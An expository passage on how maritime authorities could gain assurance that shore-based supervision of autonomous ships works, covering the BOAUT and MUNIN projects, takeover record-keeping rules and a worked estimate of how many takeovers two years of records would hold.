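A risk study can show how supervision might fail, but an approving authority also needs evidence that it works. The University of York's *Boundaries Of AUTonomy (BOAUT)* project asked whether anyone can give assurance that autonomous ships monitored from shore operate as safely as manned ships. It investigated how operators ashore can detect and diagnose hazardous deviations in time to act. This standard is demanding, but it is the right one, because an operator who sees that a ship has left its track and then needs ten minutes to find out why cannot help in time.

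Earlier tests in the MUNIN project suggest that authorities should assess each task separately. According to MUNIN's *Final Report Shore Control Centre* (2015), tests of the centre itself were mostly successful, but tests of the support for remote manoeuvring were not fully successful. The report concluded that a centre for real use needed more research. The technology has improved a great deal since then, but a centre may still be good at monitoring ships and sending them new routes without being fit to berth one. A single certificate for "remote operation" should therefore cover both tasks only if the centre has passed a test of each.

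### What operating records can add

Owners and suppliers tend to publish the number of ships a centre supervises, such as three at Massterly's centre in Horten. To judge whether the operators can supervise that many, an authority also needs to know how often the ships call for help, how long each call takes and how many calls overlap.

Ships could collect this information routinely. The Japanese draft requires a record of when each takeover is requested and when it happens, whether the person taking over is on board or ashore. It also requires a record of the surrounding conditions that the system used to decide whether it had left its ODD. The MASS Code calls for enough data to reconstruct the ship's operations, including remote ones, but owners need to keep the data for only 30 days.

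How long a ship's records are kept matters because takeovers are rare. A ship that sailed continuously and left its operating limits once per 1,000 hours would average less than one exit in 30 days and about 18 in two years. If its monitor also raised a false alarm every 100 hours, and the supervisor took over each time, two years of records would contain about 190 takeovers. If every one took five minutes or less, the owner could be reasonably confident that at least 98% of takeovers in similar conditions would too.

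Like laboratory experiments, such records would show when someone took control but not when that person understood the situation. However, they would include nights when the supervisor was berthing another ship, which drills leave out.
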